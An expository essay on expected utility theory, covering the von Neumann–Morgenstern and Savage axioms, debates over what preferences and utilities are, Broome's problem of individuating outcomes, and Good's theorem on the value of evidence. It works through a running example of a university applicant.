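# Preference satisfaction as the measure of success in expected utility theory, and where preferences come from

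## The parts of an expected utility calculation

Expected utility theory is the standard account in philosophy and economics of how a rational agent should choose when she does not know what her choice will lead to. Each possible outcome of an act has a number, called its utility. The act's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Economists also use the theory to predict what people will choose, and the predictions often fail. Philosophers mostly treat it as normative, an account of how people ought to decide, whether or not they decide that way.

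In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that utility could not be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives his example of a lottery ticket with equal chances of winning 20,000 ducats and nothing. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper may not, although the chances and prizes are the same for both. Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to measure preference, a comparison in which the agent ranks one of two alternatives above the other. Preferences need not be selfish. If someone prefers giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, the gift has a higher utility for her.

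If utility measures preference, an agent does well when the world is as she prefers it to be, whether or not she knows this or enjoys it. This is called preference satisfaction. Her preferences determine both what she should aim at and, afterwards, how well things went. Whether preferences should play both roles depends partly on how people acquire them, which the calculation leaves out.

### Whether to apply

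A person is deciding whether to apply to a university. She would most like to apply and get a place. She would rather not apply, and save herself the effort, than apply and be rejected.

Her acts are the things she can do, in this case applying or not applying. The states of the world are the facts outside her control that the result depends on. Here, the university is either disposed to accept her or not. An outcome is the result of an act in a given state, described in every respect she cares about. She cares about the effort as well as the place, so a full outcome would be "effort and no place" rather than just "no place".

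When someone is deciding whether to apply to a university, the calculation uses one set of probabilities for both acts, so the states have to be independent of what she does. The state is therefore the university's disposition to admit her rather than its decision, which depends partly on whether she applies. A smoker deciding whether to quit has the same problem if he takes the length of his life as the state, since quitting may change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how to fix this by using his body's propensity to react to smoking as the state instead.

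Suppose the applicant thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the university would accept her, and that her utilities are these:

| | Disposed to accept (0.4) | Not disposed to accept (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | effort and a place: 20 | effort and no place: −10 |
| Do not apply | no effort, no place: 0 | no effort, no place: 0 |

The general formula for an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(outcome of A in s),

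where the sum runs over all the states s. For the two acts it gives

EU(apply) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

EU(do not apply) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.

She should apply. The 2 is an average rather than a forecast, since applying will leave her at either 20 or −10. If the probability of a favourable university is p, applying is worth 20p − 10(1 − p), or 30p − 10, which is above zero when p is greater than one third.

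### Where the utilities come from

The arithmetic is easy. What needs explaining is the 20, the −10 and the 0.

Her ranking of the three outcomes does not determine their utilities. Any three descending numbers would record the same ranking, and some of them would reverse the advice. If staying at home had utility 5 and the other two numbers stayed the same, she should not apply, because applying would have an expected utility of only 2. The *Normative Theories* entry makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for walking dry with the umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

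Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by asking about gambles as well as outcomes. In the procedure now called the standard gamble, the applicant chooses between staying at home for certain and a lottery that gives her either the best outcome (effort and a place) or the worst (effort and no place). If the chance of the best outcome is close to 1, she takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0, she stays at home. She is indifferent at some chance in between, which for her is one third.

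That places staying at home one third of the way up a scale from the worst outcome to the best. If we assign the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, staying at home has utility 1/3; if we assign them −10 and 20, it has utility 0. One third is also the probability at which applying becomes worthwhile. Applying is itself a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, so she would apply at the same odds at which she would give up staying at home for the lottery.

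The choice of −10 and 20 as the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change which act has the higher expected utility. On the scale from 0 to 1, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 and not applying has 1/3, so applying is still better. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way. Just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, a utility of 20 is not twice as good as a utility of 10, and the 0 for staying at home does not indicate whether she would be content there. The ratios between differences are meaningful, however. Getting a place is 20 above staying at home, and staying at home is 10 above a wasted application, so the first gap is twice the second. On the other scale the gaps are 2/3 and 1/3, and the ratio is again two to one.

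The numbers also can't be used to compare people. A second applicant might rank the outcomes in the same order and also be indifferent at one chance in three. One of the two could be delighted with a place, while the other saw it only as the least bad outcome. They would still have identical preferences, and identical utilities once the ends of the scale were set.

### The four axioms

All this assumes that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this averaging follows from certain axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries. The usual modern statement has four axioms.

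*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. The applicant must be able to rank staying at home against a one-in-five chance of a place, a one-in-four chance, and so on without gaps. This is plausible when the options resemble each other, as investment portfolios do. It is much less plausible when someone must compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, denies that rationality requires completeness, since people often cannot reach a judgement and sometimes should not, for instance when decisive information is about to arrive. Some economists guarantee completeness by defining a preference as a disposition to choose, because a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. Bradley replies that a preference in that sense could neither explain nor justify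 her choice. The argument he finds most cogent is for a weaker requirement, that a person should be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without having to give up any she already has.

The *transitivity* axiom requires that if someone likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Suppose an applicant with a place to read history prefers law to history, medicine to law, and history to medicine. She swaps history for law and law for medicine, then pays a small fee to swap medicine for history. She is back where she began, minus the fee, and could repeat the cycle. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that noticing such a circle in his own preferences made him uncomfortable in much the same way as noticing a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of the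 three preferences. Not everyone accepts the axiom. A buyer might compare one pair of cars by speed, the next by safety and the last by looks, and the philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why the three resulting preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

Under the continuity axiom, if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The applicant's one-in-three gamble is such a lottery. The axiom rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death, even though they would say that no risk of death is worth taking for $10.

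Under *independence*, if the applicant likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a given chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, when the rest of the lottery is the same. Suppose there is an even chance that her employer will send her abroad next year, in which case it wouldn't matter whether she had applied. If she would rather apply than not, she should still prefer "abroad or apply" to "abroad or not apply", since the two differ only if she isn't sent abroad.

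Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais devised the case in the early 1950s. In the *Decision Theory* entry's version there are a hundred numbered tickets, of which one is drawn at random:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
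| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they would hate to get nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4, where they may get nothing whichever they choose. No utilities fit both preferences. If the utility of $0 is 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever lottery is chosen, so under independence they should not affect the preference.

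One way to defend the axiom is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may well be worse than just getting nothing, and if a person cares about the difference, it belongs in the description. The drawback is that with enough redescription, almost any pattern of choice will satisfy the axiom.

### What a representation theorem states

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries obey the four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not imply that she calculates expected utilities. And although the calculation goes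 from utilities to preferences, it is the preferences that explain the utilities. A place has utility 20 because of what she prefers, so that number is not the reason she prefers going there to staying at home.

The applicant's case shows the main idea of the proof. Continuity means that every outcome is as good to her as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Independence lets her replace an outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. Suppose a lottery gives her a half chance of staying at home and a half chance of a place. Staying at home is as good to her as a one-third chance of a place, so the lottery is as good as a chance of a place equal to ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1, or ⅔. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility on the scale from 0 to 1, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

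### Probabilities from preferences

Universities, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated chances, so the 0.4 in the table is the applicant's own degree of confidence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no way of finding it. Savage's 1954 book derives both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

Savage describes a decision in terms of states, consequences (his word for outcomes) and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act pairs each state with a consequence. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

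Savage infers what a person believes from how she bets. Someone holding a brown egg and a white one will win a dollar if the egg she picks turns out to be good. If she picks the brown one, she thinks it is more likely to be good. Assigning a number to a belief requires a finer comparison. The applicant could choose between winning a prize if the university is disposed to accept her and winning the same prize if a ticket drawn from a hundred is among the first n. If she is indifferent when n is 40, her probability that the university is disposed to accept her is 0.4. Savage makes such comparisons possible with an axiom under which events can be as improbable as one likes, as a particular sequence of many coin tosses is.

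Five more axioms go with it. Preferences among acts must be complete and transitive, and they must obey Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. The size of the prize must not affect which event a person bets on, and she must not be indifferent among all acts. According to Joyce (2009), in *Savage's Theory*, anyone whose preferences satisfy the constraints automatically ranks acts by expected utility. The probabilities that Savage obtains are unique, and the utilities are again unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

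The remaining axiom, which matters most for the applicant's table, requires an outcome to be worth the same in every state in which it occurs. Without it, bets would not reveal beliefs. If the prize in the betting test were a year's free rent in the university's town, the applicant might bet on being accepted even if she thought rejection more likely, because the rent would be useless to her if she were rejected. Savage gives the example of a person choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic that may or may not be near water. Owning the suit is worth more if the picnic is near water, so Savage does not count it as a consequence. He does count a refreshing swim with friends, and sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket.

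The table assigns 0 to staying at home in both columns. If she would mind staying at home more when the university would have accepted her, "no effort, no place" describes two different outcomes, which should have separate utilities. If the missed chance has a utility of −3 and the other outcome stays at 0, not applying has an expected utility of −1.2.

Describing outcomes more finely creates a problem for Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes. Once "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent has to rank an act that delivers lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey's later framework, which attaches both probability and desirability to propositions, avoids such acts.

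Decision theorists thus derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, which they take as given. Bradley describes a buyer who knows every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari and is still unsure whether speed matters more than safety. He writes that decision theorists usually ignore this sort of doubt because they assume, often without noticing, that a thing is valuable to an agent just because she desires or prefers it. The axioms constrain only how her preferences fit together. One applicant may want the place because she has loved chemistry since childhood, another because her parents never let her imagine anything else. If both would accept the standard gamble at one chance in three, they have the same three utilities, and both should apply at a probability of 0.4.

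## One function as both goal and score

Suppose the applicant applies and the university rejects her. Applying had an expected utility of 2 and staying at home had 0, so she chose correctly, even though she ended up with −10. Somebody with the same preferences and beliefs who stayed at home would have chosen wrongly but ended up with 0.

Both judgements rest on the same three numbers. Before she chooses, her utility function serves as her goal, ranking her acts by expected utility. Afterwards it serves as her score, measuring how good the actual outcome is. Probabilities matter only to the goal. Once the university has turned her down, she has made the effort and has no place, which has a utility of −10 however likely it was beforehand. If the university gives her a place on Monday but the letter arrives on Thursday, her score is 20 from Monday, before she hears the news.

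In this example the right choice usually turns out badly, because applying has a 0.6 probability of leaving her 10 worse off than staying at home. If she faced a hundred independent choices like this one, and the utilities simply added up, applying every time would leave her with about 40 × 20 − 60 × 10 = 200, and never applying would leave her with 0. But it isn't obvious why someone who chooses only once, as she does, should care about an average.

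A bad score can still be evidence of an earlier mistake. If her 0.4 was a careless guess, and she could have learned from the admissions figures that her chance was 0.1, then applying had an expected utility of −7 at that probability, and her mistake was in what she believed about the university. In Newcomb's problem, where a person's choice is evidence of how much money is already waiting for her, decision theorists disagree about whether the people who end up richer chose better.

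### Goals that are met or unmet

In everyday speech, a goal is something a person either reaches or fails to reach. Early research on automated planning, in which a computer program works out a sequence of actions, mostly used goals of this kind. The programmer describes the current state of the world, the desired state, and the possible operations. Any plan that ends in the desired state is a success. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed three planning conferences from the 1990s and found that 55 of 67 papers defined success this way.

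When the results of actions are uncertain, such a planner can look for the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Haddawy and Hanks asked when that amounts to maximising expected utility. It does so only if utility takes just two values, a high one, h, for every course of events that ends with the goal met and a low one, l, for every other. If a plan reaches the goal with probability q, then

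EU(plan) = q × h + (1 − q) × l = l + q × (h − l),

which rises with q, so the most probable success is also the plan with the highest expected utility. With a third value the match breaks down. Suppose that failure has utility 0, reaching the goal cheaply has utility 10, and reaching it at some expense has utility 9. A plan with a 0.95 chance of the expensive success has an expected utility of 8.55. One with a 0.9 chance of the cheap success has 9, although it is more likely to fail.

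If the planner's goal is "she has a place", it will recommend applying at a probability of 0.4 and also at 0.01, because the goal is unmet whether she is rejected after weeks of work or never applies. The applicant gives those outcomes utilities of −10 and 0, so she would apply only if the probability were above one third. If she is rejected, the planner's score is the same as if she had never applied, but her own utility is 10 lower.

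All-or-nothing goals have a practical advantage because a program can work backwards from a description of the goal to the operations that would achieve it. If the program can only compare complete courses of events, in the worst case it must generate whole plans, compare them and start again. Haddawy and Hanks keep the goal description but allow degrees of success. In their model, delivering three tons of rocks to a depot can be better than delivering two, while delivering less than two is useless, and the planner can weigh deliveries against the fuel they use.

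### Whether utility is something to aim at

Calling the utility function a goal suggests that the applicant wants utility the way she wants a place. Economists once thought so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough and that economists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind.

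On this behavioural reading, saying that the applicant prefers applying means that she applies, or would if she had the option. On the mental reading, her preference is a state of mind that helps cause her choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, for instance, takes a preference to be a person's judgement of which option is better once she has considered everything relevant. Sources disagree about how many economists still side with Samuelson. The encyclopedia entry reports that most did not follow him, but *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) describes the behavioural reading as still common in economics.

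If utilities only represent preferences, the instruction to "maximise expected utility" gives the applicant no aim beyond the ones she already has, the place and the saved effort. If her preferences obey the axioms, she is already maximising, whatever she wants, and if they don't, she has no utility function to maximise. She can still use the theory to check whether her preferences clash.

If utility is a mental quantity, such as the strength of her desires, she could aim at it, but we would need a reason why she should maximise its average. Suppose we could measure how strongly she desires each outcome, and found 20 for getting a place, 0 for staying at home and −10 for being rejected. Suppose also that she is cautious and applies only if her chance of a place is at least even, so at a probability of 0.4 she stays at home. Measured by the strength of her desires, she has failed to maximise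 expected utility, since applying comes to 2 and staying at home to 0. But the standard gamble puts staying at home halfway between the worst outcome and the best, at 5, and on that scale she was right to stay. The representation theorem yields this second scale, and gives no reason why she should have averaged the strengths of her desires instead.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the mental reading is better for describing how people choose, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behavioural one. The cautious applicant shows why the second claim is attractive. If her utilities merely represent her preferences, nobody has to explain why she should average her desires, and the argument can rest on the axioms.

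Meacham and Weisberg criticise that kind of argument in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2010). They point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. Likewise, the theorem shows only that a person's preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximiser. In their example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. The theorem still yields his old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

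Such a mind would be impossible if beliefs and desires were simply whatever produces a person's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an additional and doubtful assumption about psychology, since beliefs and desires are also tied up with emotions, perception and memory. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. People who accept the behavioural reading have a better reply, because they never claimed that utilities describe Holmes's mind and so lose nothing if utilities fail to describe it. But on that reading the theory only requires Holmes to have consistent preferences, and no longer requires him to act on what he wants and believes. Meacham and Weisberg would rather keep real desires and give the maximising rule a more modest defence than a theorem, the kind used for principles in ethics,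 by weighing its advantages and comparing it with considered judgements about cases.

Thoma disagrees with Okasha about the descriptive use of decision theory. The usual argument for the mental reading is that beliefs and desires explain what people do. Someone drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes the mug contains some. If preference is just choice, "she drank because she preferred to" only repeats that she drank. Thoma replies that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be the desires of everyday explanation. An outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, so her preference would be for, say, drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. People often act for good reasons without having an attitude to anything so specific. Thoma would therefore treat preferences as a record of choices,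 from which we can infer simpler desires. The record can include choices made from habit or impulse as well as those made after careful deliberation, and researchers have applied the theory to rats and pigeons.

Mentalists have an answer here too. Franz Dietrich and Christian List count a preference as a mental state simply because it plays desire's role in producing choices. Such a state might respond to the flatmate's share of the coffee even if the drinker has never thought about it. Thoma's own account still explains choices by desires. She disagrees with the mentalists about whether "preference" and "utility" name those desires.

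The same issue arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, and found that utility functions fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, and in free-form questions these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A good fit shows that the answers are orderly. As with the cash machine, it doesn't show that the model wants anything or that the fitted utilities determine its behavior outside such questions.

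### Why a good score cannot justify the goal

One of the applicants in the earlier comparison wanted a place because her parents never let her imagine anything else. If she gets in, she scores 20, the same as the applicant who has loved chemistry since childhood. Her score is high because she preferred this outcome, regardless of where the preference came from. No result could show that she would have done better to want something else, because the only measure of "better" is what she wants.

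When one fixed utility function is both the goal and the score, the score cannot be used to judge the goal. Someone who chooses to move to a place may hate it once she is there, but then either she had a false belief about what it would be like, or her preferences have changed and there are now two utility functions to score the outcome by. A separate standard can also come from outside the agent, as when biologists score an animal's behaviour by its number of descendants.

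Many decision theorists accept this, following the philosopher David Hume. Hume wrote in 1740 that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger (quoted in Mamou, 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it came with a false judgement, and that even then the fault lay in the judgement.

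On this view, we can object to a preference without calling it irrational. The course notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describe a person in an abusive relationship whose partner manipulates her into doing things that hurt or degrade her. Given how strongly she wants to please the partner, her choices may maximize her expected utility. If we defined her utility as her welfare, we would have to say that she is bad at getting what she wants. It is more accurate to say that she gets what she wants, but that a healthy person would want something else. The judgement about what a healthy person would want has to come from outside decision theory.

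John Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), distinguishes two versions of Hume's position. An extreme Humean says that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but says that some combinations are. On the moderate view, it is irrational to prefer an act with a worse result when one has no other preference between the acts, or to have preferences that break the axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity. The standard theory takes the moderate position, and Broome argues that this position is untenable.

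### Which outcomes count as different

In Broome's example, a man named Maurice prefers a quiet time at home to a trip to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to a mountaineering trip, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and home, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids.

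His reasons make sense, though, and he has an obvious defence. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains, and feeling a coward, is another. With the two kept apart, his ranking is

home (having refused Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having refused the mountains),

and the cycle has gone. The trouble is that everybody can use this defence. Take any cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Divide A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", put one at the top and the other at the bottom, and the ranking is transitive. If people may distinguish outcomes however they like, no pattern of choices between pairs of options violates transitivity, and the moderate Humean's rule forbids nothing.

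The case of the student who pays to swap her way back to history, known as a money pump, doesn't settle the matter, because she can say that history chosen over medicine is a different outcome from the history she gave up for law. She can then claim that she paid for something she didn't have before. Filipović (2024) notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that money pumps don't help here unless we have already decided to describe outcomes as exchangeable goods, such as a place on a course. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity differently, by comparing preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be hard to say what measuring length meant, so he argued that we should also interpret people in a way that makes their preferences transitive. But an interpreter who always does this will never find anyone with intransitive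 preferences.

Broome's own solution is to limit the distinctions people may draw. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, people may draw any distinctions they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. If refusing the mountains is cowardly, Maurice may count the two evenings at home as different. Both versions make some preferences irrational, however well they fit with the person's others, and a Humean cannot accept that. Broome concludes that a Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

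His test is hard to apply. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that, if he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes that evening a different outcome, we need to know whether it is rational for Maurice to prefer avoiding that feeling, which is what the test was supposed to settle.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate position without judging anyone's reasons. Maurice ranks "home, having refused Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so by transitivity he must rank "home, having refused Rome" above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home means refusing it. But he can ask whether he would rather stay at home than climb if cowardice were not a consideration. If he would, his preferences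 are coherent. If he would rather climb even then, or had never noticed the cycle, they are irrational.

Mamou objects that Dreier's question doesn't suit everyone with Maurice's pattern of choices. He imagines a woman who prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, and home to Rome because being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices form the same cycle and seem just as reasonable, but nothing suggests that she would ever rather stay at home than ski. In her case, the option that needs dividing is Rome. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but Mamou complains that people would then have to check every such imaginary comparison before they could call themselves rational. He suggests that decision theory presupposes a description that already contains everything relevant to the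 agent, so nobody can add distinctions afterwards to remove an apparent inconsistency. He leaves the question of what makes a description good to a separate theory.

Filipović thinks both proposals are too permissive. His example is Herb, an investor who wants only a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates certain shares when certain others are on offer. He can supply the imaginary preferences that Dreier asks for. The pairings clearly matter to him, so Mamou's complete description will include them. Filipović concludes that it would be better to stop dividing outcomes and accept that transitivity holds for only some kinds of decision.

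A moderate Humean can still criticise Herb if a higher return really is his only objective. The pairings are then irrelevant to that objective, and his cycle is irrational by the means-end rule that Hume himself accepted. If Herb also cares about the pairings, his preferences are odd, but less odd than preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger. Whether he is irrational therefore depends on what he cares about, which his choices alone don't reveal. Maurice's choices can't settle Dreier's question to him either, because it concerns a comparison that nobody could ever observe him making. So Broome's objection is most damaging to the behavioural reading, on which a preference consists only of actual and possible choices. On the mental reading, transitivity still rules out some combinations of preferences, but only someone who knows a good deal about the agent's mind can tell which.

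### Guiding, assessing and explaining

Besides scoring outcomes with utilities, decision theorists use them to advise a person on a choice, to assess whether she chose rationally, and to explain or predict what she does. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in his 2009 book *Decision Theory and Rationality* that no single understanding of utility is fit for all of these tasks. Buchak (2009), in a review with the same title, finds his argument mostly convincing.

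Suppose first that utility measures what a person chooses. The applicant can use it to make her preferences consistent with each other. But if she has never faced a decision like this one, her choice cannot conflict with earlier ones, so there is no basis for criticising it. Nor can a preference defined by her choices explain them. One might count only her considered preferences, where what she chooses agrees with what she says she prefers. When the two disagree, however, she has to decide which to endorse, which requires another considered preference, and so on without end.

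Utility could instead measure how good the outcomes really are. We could then criticise an agent's choice even if she had never made that kind of choice before. But this measure would neither help her choose nor explain her choices, because she can only act on what she believes is good, not on facts she is unaware of. Her goal and her score would also differ, because she would aim for what she believes is good but be scored on how good the outcome actually is.

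The problem of telling outcomes apart also arises here. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between responses to a disease threatening 600 lives. They tended to prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, people tended to prefer a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die to the certain loss of 400. We have to treat "200 people are saved" and "400 lives are lost" as different outcomes to explain these choices, but as the same outcome to criticise them. Bermúdez finds a further conflict in choices over time. A person deciding whether to go to a bar can act only on what she wants now, but anyone assessing or explaining her evening treats her as a single agent throughout.

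Bermúdez denies that we can respond by using a different notion of utility for each task, because he thinks the tasks depend on one another. He argues that we ought to bring our preferences into line with the axioms only because we deliberate with those preferences, so a theory that cannot guide deliberation has no authority to assess it. He concludes that decision theory can perform none of its tasks.

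Buchak thinks that the two halves of Bermúdez's case undermine each other. The first half relies on the idea that we assess more than the agent can deliberate about, including whether she has described her problem properly. If so, the theory's authority to assess her cannot come entirely from its role in guiding her. Bermúdez also allows that some versions of the theory can guide a person without being able to assess her, which should be impossible if a theory can do either task only when it can do both.

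Buchak is inclined to accept that a theory can assess choices without helping anyone make them. Someone who wants a theory to do both could assess only what an agent does with the facts available to her. By that standard, an applicant who never thought of a cheaper course nearby, or who described her options badly, may deserve criticism, but not for being irrational in the decision theorist's sense.

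## How evidence about success enters the calculation

Suppose that before she decides, the applicant consults an adviser who knows the university better than she does. He reads her file and reports whether the university is disposed to accept her, and he is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not it is. His report should change her confidence that the university is disposed to accept her, although it doesn't affect the disposition itself.

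Bayes' rule gives the new probability. She could hear a favourable report because the university is disposed to accept her and the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. She could also hear one because the university is not so disposed and he is wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. So

P(disposed to accept | favourable report) = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73.

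This is less than 0.8 because she initially thought rejection more likely. After an unfavourable report, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.48), or about 0.14. Decision theorists call this way of updating probabilities conditionalization.

Her utilities have not changed, so applying is still worth 30p − 10, where p is her new probability. That is 11.8 after a favourable report and −5.7 after an unfavourable one, so she should apply only if the adviser's report is favourable, and otherwise stay at home.

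This fits Savage's requirement that an outcome be worth the same in every state. Evidence that seems to change an outcome's worth may only change the probabilities of the more specific outcomes it covers. Suppose the applicant visits the university, finds it gloomy, and wants the place less. "Effort and a place" covers both enjoying the course, which is worth 30 to her, and being miserable there, which is worth −20. If she had thought the chances were 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 20, the figure in her table. If the visit raises the chance of misery to 0.6, the average falls to 0, but the utilities of enjoying the course and of being miserable stay the same. Cases in which an outcome's worth depends on what she believes, or in which she comes to care about different things, need separate treatment.

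### What the advice is worth

The applicant can work out what the report is worth to her before she hears it. With probability 0.44 it will be favourable, and she will apply, with an expected utility of 11.8. Otherwise she will stay at home and get 0. Her expected utility is therefore 0.44 × 11.8, or about 5.2, with the report, compared with 2 without it.

The gain of 3.2 comes entirely from the unfavourable report, which stops her from making an application worth −5.7. After a favourable report she applies, as she would have done anyway. An adviser who was right only 55 per cent of the time would be useless to her, because even after an unfavourable report from him her probability of success would be 0.35, just above the one third at which applying becomes worthwhile, and she would still apply. An infallible adviser would raise the value of the problem to 0.4 × 20 = 8.

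In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces back to the early twentieth century. Someone betting on a racehorse can work out its chances from the name of the jockey alone, or from everything she knows about the race. The puzzle is why she should prefer the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to the evidence behind it. Good answered that she can expect to do better with it. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Savage included a version in his 1954 book.

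The table below illustrates the proof with the applicant's numbers. It splits each act's expected utility between the two reports she might hear. For example, a favourable report contributes 0.32 × 20 − 0.12 × 10 = 5.2 to the expected utility of applying.

| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 5.2 | −3.2 | 2 |
| Do not apply | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the adviser, she has to choose one row and take its total, which is 2 at best. With him, she can take the better entry in each column, which gives 5.2 + 0. Picking the best entry column by column can never give less than picking one row for all the columns. In general, if e is a possible result of the observation, let

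f(A, e) = Σ P(s) × P(e | s) × U(outcome of A in s),

where the sum runs over the states s. Good's theorem then follows from the inequality

Σₑ max_A f(A, e) ≥ max_A Σₑ f(A, e).

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result.

The theorem concerns what she can expect beforehand, and the advice may still turn out badly. There is a 0.08 probability that the adviser will talk her out of applying to a university that would have accepted her, leaving her with a score of 0 instead of 20.

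### When free evidence can do harm

"Free" evidence must require none of the agent's time, effort or money. Gathering it must also leave the states and outcomes unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography first finds out who the villain is, which spoils the novel.

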